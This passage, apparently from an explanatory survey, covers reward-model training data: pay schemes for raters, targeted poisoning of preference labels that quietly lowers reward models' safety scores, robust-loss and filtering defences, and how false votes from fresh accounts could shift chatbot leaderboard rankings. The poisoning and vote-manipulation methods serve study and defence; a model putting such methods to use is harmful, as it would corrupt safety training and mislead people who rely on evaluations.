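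Liu and colleagues also analysed how to base raters' pay on such checks. The company cannot observe effort directly, so it can either pay a bonus to raters who pass a threshold or make pay rise steadily with the measured agreement. It does worse under either scheme than if it could observe effort directly. With *n* checks per rater, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) for the threshold bonus and 1/*n* for steadily rising pay. Quadrupling the checks therefore cuts the shortfall to a little under half in the first case and to a quarter in the second. No contract shrinks it faster than 1/*n*. Earlier researchers had favoured threshold bonuses, but they assumed that raters choose between a few fixed levels of effort.

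### How few changed labels matter

Random labeling errors do less damage than the same number of deliberate ones. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs and tested how often they preferred safe responses. Reversing 5% of the labels at random left the smaller model's safety score almost unchanged, at 92.8 compared with 92.3. Reversing 0.5% of the labels, about 500 pairs chosen for their effect on safety, reduced it to 83.1. A larger model's score fell from 94.9 to 86.9. The smaller model's score on ordinary chat hardly moved, so a developer who tested only general quality would have missed the change. Shi and colleagues did not train chatbots with these reward models.

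Robust training methods mostly address random errors. One approach assumes that every label has the same probability *ε* of being reversed and replaces the ordinary loss with

[(1 − *ε*) × loss for the recorded choice − *ε* × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2*ε*).

The corrected loss, averaged over random label reversals, equals the loss on the correct labels. This guarantee fails if an attacker chooses which labels to reverse. When 0.5% of labels are reversed, *ε* is 0.005, and the corrected loss is almost identical to the ordinary loss.

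Other guarantees cover labels chosen by an attacker, but only for simplified models. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves that the number of labels an attacker must reverse grows with how strongly the original data conflict with the attacker's goal. It also gives conditions under which no set of reversals of a given size can succeed. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds for attackers who add false pairs. The number of pairs they need grows in proportion to the size of the existing dataset, so a larger dataset need not reduce the share of false pairs required.

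A developer can also remove suspicious pairs before training. Shi and colleagues dropped the 4% of pairs that seemed to improve safety least, or to reduce it, and the two models' safety scores rose to 94.2 and 96.5. Nobody had tampered with those data, so the test does not show that the method would find an attacker's labels. A consensus model could override a lone attacker's label only if other raters had labeled the same pair.

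### False votes on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank chatbots using votes from anyone who visits the site. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor compares responses from two unnamed models, and the site combines the votes using a variant of the Bradley–Terry model, as *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) notes. Few voters see the same responses, but the same models appear in thousands of votes, so one vote per pair of responses is enough to rank the models.

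Many of the models are nearly tied. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Carbon led the ranking for the second week of November 2026 with 1,526 points and Gemini 4 Argon had 1,522, a difference within the margin of error. On this scale, a gap of *g* points gives the higher-ranked model a 1 / (1 + 10^(−*g*/400)) chance of winning a vote. A four-point lead therefore corresponds to winning 50.6% of votes, and the leader would beat Kimi K3.1 Pro, in 24th place with 1,485 points, only 56% of the time.

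Relatively few false votes can create gaps this small. If a model has 10,000 honest votes and wins half of them against opponents of equal strength, about 120 false wins would add four points. The manipulator must first work out which response came from the favoured model, since the site hides the names until after the vote. The platform can make such a gain less useful by treating a lead of a few points as a tie, but a larger campaign could still move a model past several others.

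Estimating each voter's reliability, as Crowd-BT does, would help only if the platform could recognise the same voter across many votes. A manipulator who used a new account for every vote would have no record to check, and one who kept the same account could build a good record by voting honestly whenever the favoured model is absent.
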